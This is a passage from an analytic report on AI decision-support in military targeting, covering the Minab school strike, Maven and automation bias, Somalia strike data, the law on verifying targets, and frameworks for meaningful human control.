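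This would be an omission error, but it differs from most of those in the experiments because the staff may have been wrong about what the software was designed to do. The students in Skitka's cockpit experiment knew that their aid was supposed to announce events and that it sometimes failed. At Central Command, some people may have treated the lack of a warning from Maven as evidence that the record was current, although Maven was not checking this.

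Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Even if Palantir is right about its responsibilities, the staff's expectation could have weakened the human check. Palantir later added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

Bloomberg's account, in which staff waited for a warning that never came, seems to conflict with CNN's, in which officials ignored warnings, but both could be true. The platform that CNN's sources described may not have been Maven, or different people may have seen different screens. The warnings may also have been general reminders that a file was old, while some staff expected Maven to detect a specific contradiction in it. In a database where many files are years out of date, general reminders could appear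 so often that people stop treating them as a reason to wait.

The two accounts also point to different failures. People who wait for the software to warn them rely on it too much, while people who dismiss a correct warning rely on it too little. Calling everything that happened at Minab automation bias would hide the possibility that people dismissed a correct warning.

### Were humans or AI to blame?

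Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the targets, despite early speculation that AI chose the school by itself. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's language model Claude, which is built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

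Albergotti's sources went further and blamed humans. They said people had compiled the target list over many years, failed to recognise the changes in the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because software can compare far more images and documents than human staff can. The military was also using AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was neither.

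This argument is convincing about the origin of the error, because the false entry predated the AI-supported campaign and no public evidence suggests that a vision model classified the school as a base. An automated comparison with recent images or an online map would plausibly have caught the mistake.

It explains less well why no one corrected the error before the missiles were launched. An AI system can affect a human check even if it did not make the original mistake. It can increase the number of targets, shorten the time for each or give staff the impression that it has already looked for problems. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small". He added that when software does so much of the work of combining intelligence, design flaws can easily have outsized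 effects.

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths in his experience often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies existing military tasks can make the same error faster. He cares less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess its strikes can't tell whether its tools are helping.

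Albergotti's article appeared in March, six months before Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the internal review had identified overreliance on AI as one of the causes. The later report is consistent with the finding that people maintained the faulty record, but it makes "humans, not AI" an incomplete explanation, because the officials also blamed how those people used the software. The best-supported account so far is that an old human error passed through a process with fewer people and less time, and that some of those people expected the software to notice what they had missed.

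It is unclear how much each factor contributed. Central Command might still have struck the school if it had used Maven but attacked 100 targets a day, or if it had kept the same pace without Maven, supposing that had been possible. Finding out would require the logs of who opened the file, what they saw and which warnings they dismissed.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon's investigators presumably have some of these records, but the Pentagon had not released their findings by 26 November 2026, when O'Connor's article appeared. On 11 March, the New York Times had reported the preliminary finding that the United States was responsible. Officials told the newspaper they could not yet explain why nobody had double-checked the outdated information.

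In July, CNN reported that the military had not carried out its standard intelligence review of the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* says the review was delayed, while Crust News says nobody ever ordered it and quotes an official who accused Central Command of having "locked down the investigation". A separate inquiry had interviewed service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress called on 13 July for that inquiry's findings to be published.

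Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report at least until after the 3 November midterm elections, although it had been almost complete for months, according to Crust News. A UN fact-finding mission has published its own conclusions, including that the US may have committed a war crime, which the State Department rejected as not credible.

Almost everything known about the human check at Minab comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists. Several outlets agree on the outdated record and the 2019 note, so those details are fairly reliable. The claims about ignored warnings and about what staff expected from Maven come from fewer sources, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office or to a contractor.

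### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike can't show whether AI-supported targeting generally leads to more civilian deaths. In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept tried to examine this over a longer period, using American strikes in Somalia (Shabibi, 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*). Maven's vision software arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase where US special forces were stationed.

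Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts for the two years before and after the software arrived. The last row divides the minimum number of deaths by the number of strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
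| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike accounts for the rest.

That second part of the increase is uncertain. With so few strikes, the change from about one strike in seven to slightly more than one in five could easily arise by chance, and a few unusually deadly attacks can change the average. Airwars counts minimum deaths from alleged strikes, so better reporting in the later period could also raise the later figures even if nothing had really changed.

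The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at about the same time as the software. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the requirements for strikes there, which had been near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military began to use private contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each one, even without Maven.

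Maven could also have contributed. Its purposes included finding more targets and speeding up attacks, which is consistent with the rise in strikes, and its early models performed badly in unfamiliar terrain. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, which suggests that looser practices and experimental software were both introduced there for related reasons. A simple comparison of the years before and after cannot separate their effects.

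Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war. The figures weaken that claim. If the software had made strikes in Somalia much safer, one might expect deaths per strike to fall, but they rose. The looser rules could have offset a benefit from the software, so the figures don't prove that there was none.

A stronger study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, under the same rules and in similar places. It would also need to record whether a person saw the original footage, how long they had and how often they rejected a detection. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes that involved Maven remains classified, so nobody outside the military can even compare the two groups.

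## The duty to verify targets in international humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how armed forces may fight. Its main treaties oblige an attacker to verify a target, but they don't mention automated recognition or require a human in the loop. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Diplomats wrote these rules with pilots and artillery officers in mind, but the same rules determine whether a 20-second approval or a match with an old database entry is lawful.

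### The rules in the order an attacker meets them

The duty to verify targets starts from the principle of distinction. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank nearly always qualifies, but a farmhouse might qualify only while soldiers are using it.

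Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible ..." that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides this duty into four steps. The attacker gathers information about the target, judges how reliable the information is, decides whether the facts make the target lawful, and confirms that the person or object about to be hit is the one that was checked, a step Sari calls individuation. The British military manual applies the duty to everyone from commanders-in-chief to single soldiers who open fire on their own initiative, provided they have some discretion over the attack.

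If the attacker still doubts whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. If the doubt is about a building normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is not being used for military action.

States disagree about how much doubt should rule out an attack. Sari reports that the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol requires attackers to seek more information even when doubt is slight, which many lawyers reject as unrealistic. Britain applies the presumption only when doubt is substantial. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. A target with a 60 per cent chance of being lawful would meet Norway's standard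 but would hardly be a reasonable certainty.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against a fixed threshold of certainty, and Sari agrees that the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. A crew facing an incoming missile may act on weaker evidence than a staff officer choosing a building that can be attacked later. If that is right, no single confidence setting in a recognition system can represent the legal standard for all its uses.

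Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality in Article 57(2)(a)(iii) forbids attacking it if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

The duties continue after approval. Under Article 57(2)(b), the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A drone crew that sees children run out of a supposed barracks must stop the attack, even if headquarters approved the target an hour earlier.

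Long before any attack, Article 36 also requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. An autonomous weapon clearly needs such a review. A decision-support system is a harder case because, as Sari notes, it produces no physical effects itself, and lawyers disagree about whether it counts as a means or method of warfare.

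### States that never joined the Protocol

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not joined it. The Protocol therefore doesn't bind the attackers in Kabul, Gaza or Minab as a treaty.

Customary international law does bind them. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. According to the online casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the rules on conducting hostilities also exist as custom, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. Custom also matters for the American strikes in Somalia because the Protocol covers only international conflicts.

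The main dispute is about how far the customary duty extends. At a round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker from the Israeli military, talking in a personal capacity, accepted that custom requires precautions but said their exact scope was disputed. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual lists feasible precautions for verifying a target, starting with a review of whether the information is accurate and reliable. For many years the Pentagon denied in the manual that custom included a presumption of civilian status, but since July 2023 it has used the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. So the United States accepts much of the verification duty even though it rejects the treaty.

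### What counts as feasible

States usually define feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. An early draft of the Protocol would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a target correctly. Britain objected that such an absolute duty was unrealistic, and the conference adopted a feasibility standard instead.

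Attackers must make a proper effort to verify their targets, but the law doesn't require them to always be right. A strike that kills civilians by mistake may be lawful if the attacker took every feasible precaution. An attacker who fires at a building without checking it has breached the duty, even if the building turns out to be full of soldiers.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, treats a precaution as feasible if the harm it spares civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, extra staff or missed targets. Suppose a change to decision support software would halve the share of its flags that are wrong but delay its use by a month. If 20% of flags are wrong, the change removes 100 wrong flags in every 1,000, but if 1% are wrong, it removes only five. The delay might therefore be obligatory for the less accurate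 system but not for the more accurate one.

This test gives commanders a reason to measure their software's errors, but it doesn't specify how many days of delay they should accept to spare a civilian's life. The attacker makes that judgment and suffers directly from any delay, while the civilians who may die have no say.

What is feasible also depends on a force's resources. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for prosecutors concluded that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Better software can therefore make the duty more demanding. If a headquarters can automatically compare last week's satellite image with an older one, its commanders will find it harder to argue that looking for changes was impracticable.

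### Can a force excuse a missing check by its own haste?

Time pressure helps determine what is feasible. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute and believed a missile was coming at them. Staff preparing an opening day of 1,000 strikes are also short of time, but their own side chose the date and the number of targets.

Article 57 doesn't expressly distinguish between these kinds of pressure. A force could argue that hitting many targets at once stops the enemy from moving its launchers and so saves lives. This is a real military consideration, and Sari accepts that human involvement can slow targeting until the military advantage "essentially evaporates".

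The duty applies to each target separately, so the advantage of speed should also be judged for each target. A mobile launcher may disappear within minutes, but a building usually stays in place, so the attacker can check it before the campaign begins. Checking 1,000 fixed targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or little more than six working days for ten people. A force that spends weeks preparing its target lists and can launch 1,000 strikes in a day would struggle to show that these checks were impracticable.

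Staff shortages are harder to judge. The law assesses commanders on the circumstances at the time, so a commander with one analyst is expected to do only what is possible with one. But if a ministry has dismissed nine of its ten analysts, the state itself caused the shortage. Article 57(1) requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations, and the committee on the Yugoslavia bombing treated a working intelligence system as part of a commander's duties. On that reasoning, cutting the staff could itself be a breach, even if the remaining analyst did everything possible.

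No international court appears to have ruled on whether an attacker in an AI-supported campaign can be excused for missing a check because it chose to act quickly. The most convincing reading of the law is that this choice can excuse a missing check only if striking that particular target quickly brought an advantage large enough to justify the added risk. Having too many targets to check is not a sufficient excuse, because the attacker could have attacked fewer.

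### Does a human have to do the verifying?

The ICRC's 2026 position, as Sari summarises it, allows machines to perform technical tasks but requires people to decide whether an attack is lawful. An autonomous weapon selects its target after activation, so the user has to make that decision beforehand for every strike the weapon might carry out, across its whole area and period of operation. The ICRC wants limits on the targets, duration and area of such operations because nobody could realistically make that judgement without them.

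Other lawyers argue that the law prescribes a task and a standard of care but not who or what performs the task. On this view, the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" identifies who is responsible for verification and leaves them free to choose their tools. Sari adds that the equally authentic French text, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", is not confined to natural persons. This is weak support for delegating decisions to software, since the diplomats of 1977 were presumably thinking of people. The argument that attackers may choose their tools is more persuasive, because they already rely on radar and other instruments to identify targets, and nothing in Article 57 forbids it.

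Supporters of the ICRC's position can reply that some of the rules presuppose human thought, such as the presumption that applies "in case of doubt". Sari answers that a weapon can comply by holding fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. That works only if confidence falls when the identification is doubtful, and a weapon using the overconfident US Air Force model from 2021 would have kept firing.

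Sari's main argument is that a user cannot fully discharge the duty when activating a weapon that will find its own target. The duty applies to the actual person or object attacked, and at activation there is no particular target to verify yet. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the vehicle on the road is a launcher and not a lorry. If only humans may perform the legal part of verification, no autonomous weapon that selects its own targets could comply. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore rejects the premise that only humans may do it.

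Two Israeli weapons show how much verification can be left to software. The Harpy flies to a chosen area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives at a match. It aborts the attack if the radar switches off. Its software has little to interpret, because the signal it detects is very closely tied to the fact that makes the target lawful. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets in images. Operators normally assign it a particular target, but Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery. That weapon's software would do much more of the verification than the Harpy's, because it would rely on visual features that usually accompany such targets but that harmless objects might share.

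Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can estimate the harm around a target before knowing where the target is. Sari describes three possible solutions. The weapon could send its data to a person and wait for a decision, which is slow. It could weigh the harm itself, which nearly all experts consider beyond current systems. Or it could call off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which would make it much less useful.

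Sari's argument works well against the claim that a commander can finish verifying targets in an open area before anyone knows what is there, but it is weaker when the area is tightly controlled. If patrols have established that the only vessels in a stretch of sea are enemy warships, the commander has in effect verified every possible target in advance. The ICRC's proposed limits are meant to create such situations.

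Allowing delegation in principle also doesn't establish that any existing machine is good enough. Sari says this depends on the technology and the circumstances, and accepts that, other things being equal, the duty requires people to verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than a machine can.

The two positions therefore differ little in practice for decision-support systems. Sari's approach requires a human check when the check is feasible and would make verification more reliable. The ICRC requires a person to judge the particular situation. A reviewer who approves a flag every 12.5 seconds probably meets neither requirement.

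### A check at every stage

Most legal writing on decision-support systems focuses on the person who reviews the system's output. Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets covers every stage at which an error could put a civilian on the target list. People and software make a series of choices to reach the final result, and the reviewer sees only the last few.

| Stage | What the attacker must establish | Main precautions |
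|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | That the law permits attacks on this class of people or objects | Gather evidence about the class and apply the law to it before the search starts |
| Classification | That this person or object belongs to the class | Measure false positives, choose reliable features and a suitable threshold, and let a reviewer test each result |
| Identification or location | That the person or object in view is the one on the list | Measure errors in matching and tracking separately, and confirm the identity and place before the attack |

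Wolf sees little sign that states use AI for legal qualification. Lawyers and commanders decide whether members of an armed group are lawful targets, and the software then looks for people who seem to be members. An error in the legal decision would affect every member of the group, and better software could not correct it.

During classification, the software often relies on proxies, which are features that tend to accompany the legally relevant fact. A uniform is a strong proxy for membership of an army. Reports about Lavender mention much weaker ones, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones. A system can combine many weak proxies into a more useful score, but the attacker can learn how useful the score is only by measuring how often people with that score turn out to be civilians.

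The choice of threshold is therefore a legal precaution as well as a technical setting. In an example based on Wolf's, 99 per cent of the people who match every proxy are fighters, but only half of all fighters match every proxy. In a group with 1,000 fighters, a rule that requires every proxy to match would find 500 of them and wrongly flag about five civilians. Accepting partial matches would find more fighters but also flag more civilians. The commander has to justify that trade-off, and needs estimates of how many fighters would be found and how many civilians would be flagged to do so.

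A reviewer can look at the software's data and judge whether the result seems right, though this depends heavily on time, training and how understandable the system is. A reviewer can also apply a test that the software hasn't used. The reported Lavender check on whether a target was male was a weak test of this kind, because a useful one has to separate fighters from the civilians who resemble them in the data.

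Misidentifying the target can undo all this work. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for another building. If one system classifies people correctly 90 per cent of the time, a second finds the right person 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, only 81 per cent of strikes will hit a correctly classified person. Wolf's division into stages is most useful here, because a reviewer who checks only the name on the list won't notice that the phone the system is tracking now belongs to someone else.

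### A face match used to find a named fighter

If a commander wants to attack a named fighter and a drone's facial-recognition software reports a match, the commander must establish that the named person is a lawful target before relying on the match. A member of enemy armed forces usually is, and many states treat fighting members of organised armed groups in the same way. A civilian who fights occasionally is a lawful target only while taking a direct part in hostilities, which facial recognition can't establish. It also can't establish whether a fighter is trying to surrender or is too badly wounded to fight. Article 41 protects fighters in both situations.

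Facial recognition software can also match the wrong person. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* (Rosenzweig and Pacholska, 2025) reports that such software can succeed more than 99 per cent of the time with good photographs taken for the purpose, but that the error rate can reach 20 per cent or more when people are moving or the background is unclear. The paper also describes a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, a rights group, in which Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress with police photographs of people who had been arrested. Amazon replied that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent instead of the recommended 95.

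A strict threshold doesn't settle the matter either, because the base rate matters as much as the software. In this invented example, the software always recognises the fighter and wrongly matches one civilian in 200:

| Where the drone looks | Fighters present | Civilians present | Expected false matches | Chance that a match is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A busy market | 1 | 2,000 | 10 | about 9% |
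| A house where the fighter is known to be | 1 | 4 | 0.02 | about 98% |

A match alone would fail every national standard of certainty in the market. It might satisfy most of them in the house, but only if the intelligence about the house is sound and the other people there don't look like the fighter. People in a family home may well look alike. Even if the match is correct, the four civilians also make proportionality a serious issue.

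Rosenzweig and Pacholska compare a unit that fires as soon as it receives a match with a drone that fires automatically on the same match. They conclude that the two do not differ legally if the unit does nothing to corroborate the match. A clearer view, an intercepted call or a report from someone nearby could corroborate it.

Rosenzweig and Pacholska also suggest that a human check may be unnecessary when the software's confirmation rate exceeds 97.53 per cent, a published figure for human face recognition. This is a poor rule for the battlefield because the figure describes average human performance, whereas the commander needs to know the chance that this particular match is wrong. Even very accurate software would mostly pick out the wrong people in the market. A human reviewer may also have evidence besides the face. They argue more convincingly that a doubtful match is a reason to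 cancel the attack if the fighter poses no immediate threat and another opportunity is likely.

If the match is wrong but the person killed was another enemy combatant, the attack didn't violate distinction. If the person was a civilian, the attack's legality depends on whether the attacker did everything feasible to verify the target. Rosenzweig and Pacholska add that using software that isn't reliable enough could itself breach the attacker's duty of care.

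### A building whose label is years old

The US target database still listed the Minab school as a naval facility. The missiles hit the building that the planners had selected, so the planners had identified and located it correctly, but they were wrong to classify it as a military objective. Under Article 52(2), a building's contribution to military action must exist at the time of the attack or follow from an intended future use, so past military use alone isn't enough.

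The presumption about schools applies only when there is doubt, and someone who trusts the record may have none. The duty to verify matters more here because it requires the attacker to look for reasons to doubt. An analyst who checks a record's date and finds that it is ten years old should begin to doubt the record. If a recent image then shows a playground, the presumption applies and the attacker needs good evidence of military use.

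National military manuals are unusually clear that target lists must be kept current. According to Sari, the British manual requires commanders to review lists constantly and gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective when the unit moves elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty to verify it. They also require the force to have current information and to keep reassessing the target until the attack. An expert manual on air and missile warfare likewise calls for sufficiently up-to-date sources.

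How recent the information must be depends on how quickly the facts could change. A recent photograph may be enough to confirm that a bridge is still standing, though the bridge's military importance could change faster. A building's military use can end in a day, so a recent photograph of its roof may not be enough. The attacker might also need business listings, records of communications or several days of observation.

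If the reports about Minab are accurate, it seems unlikely that the United States did everything feasible to verify the target. Satellite images and public listings showed the school, and officials had reportedly ignored alerts about outdated intelligence. The target was a fixed building, and the attackers had chosen when to start the campaign. Neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the Protocol, but customary law still requires feasible verification.

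It is less certain that any particular commander broke the law. International judges assess an attack on the information reasonably available to the attacker. The analyst's 2019 note was in a system that had no link to the target database, so a court might decide that an officer couldn't reasonably have found it. The state has a weaker excuse, because it already had the information and had designed the two systems so that the warning didn't reach the people who needed it.

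### Must commanders also verify the software?

Article 57 requires attackers to verify the target but doesn't say what tools they must use. A commander who relies on a label without knowing how often such labels are wrong can't judge how much doubt remains. Wolf therefore treats it as the first precaution to measure what share of the software's flags are wrong when classification depends on proxies. If that share is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, one that can't properly distinguish military targets from civilians.

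This argument fits the existing rules. Sari's four steps include assessing the reliability of information, and a recognition model is a source of information, like an informant. An officer who never asked whether an informant's earlier reports were true would have a weak claim to have verified a target. The same applies to an officer who relies on a model that has not been tested again after being retrained or moved to a new country.

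But a low error rate doesn't verify any particular target. If tests show that 98 per cent of a system's labels are correct, a commander still doesn't know whether the next label is correct. Treating the test as sufficient would replace the duty to check each target with a duty to check a category of targets, which Sari's reading of Article 57 rules out.

A battalion commander can't inspect a model's training data or run a trial during a battle, so developers and procurement officials have to test the system in advance. When the system is a weapon, the Article 36 review is the natural place to do this. The commander can still ask when the system was last tested, on what terrain and against which objects, and refuse to rely on it outside those conditions. It would be fairest to make the state responsible for producing this information and the commander responsible for using it.

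### Who is criminally responsible?

An unlawful attack isn't necessarily a war crime. Failing to take feasible precautions breaches the law, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, doesn't list that failure as a separate crime. The closest offence is intentionally directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30 of the Statute, a crime normally requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge means being aware that a fact exists or that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

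An operator who approves a wrong label can't escape responsibility merely because a machine suggested it. In the case of the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, judges at the International Criminal Court described directing an attack as selecting the intended target and deciding on the attack, and whoever approves the label takes part in that decision. But an operator who sincerely believes that the target is a military vehicle does not intend to attack civilians. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means that the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. The mistake generally doesn't have to be reasonable.

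The attack on the hospital in Kunduz, which involved no recognition software, had a similar outcome. In 2016 the US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

Some courts accept a lower standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilfully" attacking civilians can include recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, but not simple negligence. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read Article 30 as excluding recklessness unless the Statute provides otherwise. An operator who saw a playground on the screen, suspected that the label was wrong and approved it anyway might be reckless. An operator who never looked would usually be negligent, unless they avoided looking because they feared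 what they would find.

Automation bias makes recklessness harder to prove because recklessness requires an awareness of risk, which the bias weakens. The more operators trust the software, the more sincerely they can say they had no doubts. That claim is less believable if their training taught them that one label in ten is wrong and that certain images need a second source. But it would be unfair to convict an operator for ignoring such a warning if commanders had allowed only seconds for each decision.

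The commander who designs a targeting procedure may know more about its results than the person who approves each target. Officers described a procedure for Lavender, which the Israeli army denied, in which someone approving a name could believe the target was 90 per cent likely to be a militant. A commander who applied it to thousands of names would be practically certain that some were civilians. A prosecutor could argue that this commander knew that attacks on civilians would follow in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that the commander intended to attack only militants, and that every weapon has a known rate of failure. No international court appears to have decided between these arguments.

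Superiors can also be liable under command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, it can be enough that a military commander should have known about the crimes. However, a subordinate must normally have committed a crime. If automation bias left the operator without the necessary intent, there was no war crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Developers are even further from the decision, and few will have intended an attack on civilians. Everyone involved could therefore have contributed to a wrongful death without anyone being guilty of a war crime.

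Prosecutors could still charge a commander directly for ordering attacks through a procedure that the commander knew could not distinguish civilians from fighters. Armed forces can also punish negligence under military law, for example as dereliction of duty, but only if they are willing to prosecute their own members. The United States, Israel and Iran are not members of the International Criminal Court, which can usually try their nationals only for crimes on the territory of a state that has accepted its jurisdiction.

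Article 91 of the Protocol makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. Customary law also holds states responsible for their forces' unlawful acts. This responsibility doesn't depend on proving what any operator believed. When an error has passed through a database, a recognition model and several reviewers, state responsibility is therefore usually more suitable than a criminal trial, because a claimant can rely on the combined failure without finding one person who knew enough to be guilty.

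## Human-control frameworks and what they require

The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, but lawyers disagree about whether a person must approve each one. Several frameworks address how much human involvement is enough. The campaign group Article 36 proposed a standard in 2013, the Pentagon has a directive, and the ICRC wants a treaty. The United States launched a political declaration in 2023, and a UN expert group agreed on a text in September 2026. The European Union has passed the AI Act for civil uses.

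The frameworks differ on whether a person must approve each target or whether it is enough to limit the type of target, the place and the duration beforehand. They also differ on whether they name automation bias and whether they bind anyone.

| Framework | Must a person approve each target? | Names automation bias? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36's proposal | A person must control each attack | Not in its definition | No |
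| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | No, limits can be enough | No | Only on the US military |
| ICRC's treaty proposals | Yes for people, no for some military objects | Supports the UN text's measures | No |
| Political Declaration | No | Yes | No |
| UN expert group's text | No, limits can be enough | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Two people must confirm a remote biometric match | Yes | Yes, but not for military uses |

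### What makes control meaningful

In 2013, the British group Article 36 called for "meaningful human control" over every individual attack, and later that year it set out three elements of such control. The people who plan and launch an attack must have adequate information, including why a system suggested a particular object as a target. A person must take a positive step to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

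This standard is stricter than requiring a human in the loop. By the officers' account of Lavender, a person took a positive step by approving each name. But someone who spends 20 seconds confirming that the target is male doesn't have adequate information about why the system chose him.

The proposal leaves open how large an attack can be. Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones to search a valley for an hour. If that counts as one attack, a single well-informed decision could cover targets that nobody has seen yet. If it counts as 20 attacks, a person has to consider each one.

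The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), setting two conditions for it. "Tracking" means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "Tracing" means that every outcome leads back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

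One test for tracking is whether the outcome changes when an important reason changes. At Minab, the reason for attacking the building disappeared when it became a school, but people approved the strike anyway. Tracing may have failed too, since some staff reportedly misunderstood what Maven was checking.

On this account, human approval of each target is not enough to ensure control, and it is not always necessary. A ship's defensive gun could meet both conditions without anyone approving each shot if it fires only at incoming missiles and its crew understands when it might mistake an aircraft for a missile.

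The theory is hard to turn into a rule that an engineer or a court could apply, because people in the same chain of command can have conflicting reasons. A pilot may want to spare a doubtful target that headquarters wants to destroy, and it isn't obvious whose reasons the system should follow.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. Automation bias is a threat under either definition. An operator who accepts a label without weighing the evidence may have all the information Article 36 wanted but not use it, and the attack then depends on the software's output instead of the operator's reasons.

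### The Pentagon's alternative

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, instead requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American officials chose this wording deliberately. They argue that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that exercising judgment doesn't require manual control. A commander can exercise it by deciding when, where and against what to launch a weapon that then finds its own target.

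The directive does require an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from the operator. Senior officials must generally approve such a weapon before development and again before use, though the directive exempts several kinds, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming attacks.

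The directive mainly governs how the military designs, tests and approves weapons, while Article 36's proposal focuses on what people know and do in each attack. A weapon with an excellent display could satisfy the directive's design requirement even if its crew later has no time to look at the screen. The directive also requires the weapon's users to act with appropriate care, but it sets no minimum time or amount of evidence.

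The directive covers weapons, so it doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. If Maven wrongly marks a lorry as military and an officer sends an aircraft to bomb it, neither Maven nor the aircraft counts as an autonomous weapon, because Maven carries no weapon and a person chose the target.

The Pentagon had not closed this gap when Rosen and Anderson-Samways examined its policy in *AI Decision Support Systems*, after the Iran war began in 2026. They reject the assumption that software preserves human judgement if it shapes decisions but does not carry them out, partly because of automation bias. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that a named person is accountable for each engagement involving such software, operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and lawyers review the software as a means or method of warfare.

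Reviewing every target at each stage may be affordable. Maven supported strikes on about 340 targets a day in the Iran war. Ten minutes of review per target at each of three stages would have taken 170 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts, compared with the more than 100,000 people who use Maven. Staff would also have to review suggestions that never led to a strike, which could multiply the work several times. Finding enough trained reviewers might be harder than paying for them.

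### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC's legal views influence states but don't bind them. Before the UN experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended in a working paper a treaty with two rules that the experts' draft lacked. One would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives "by nature".

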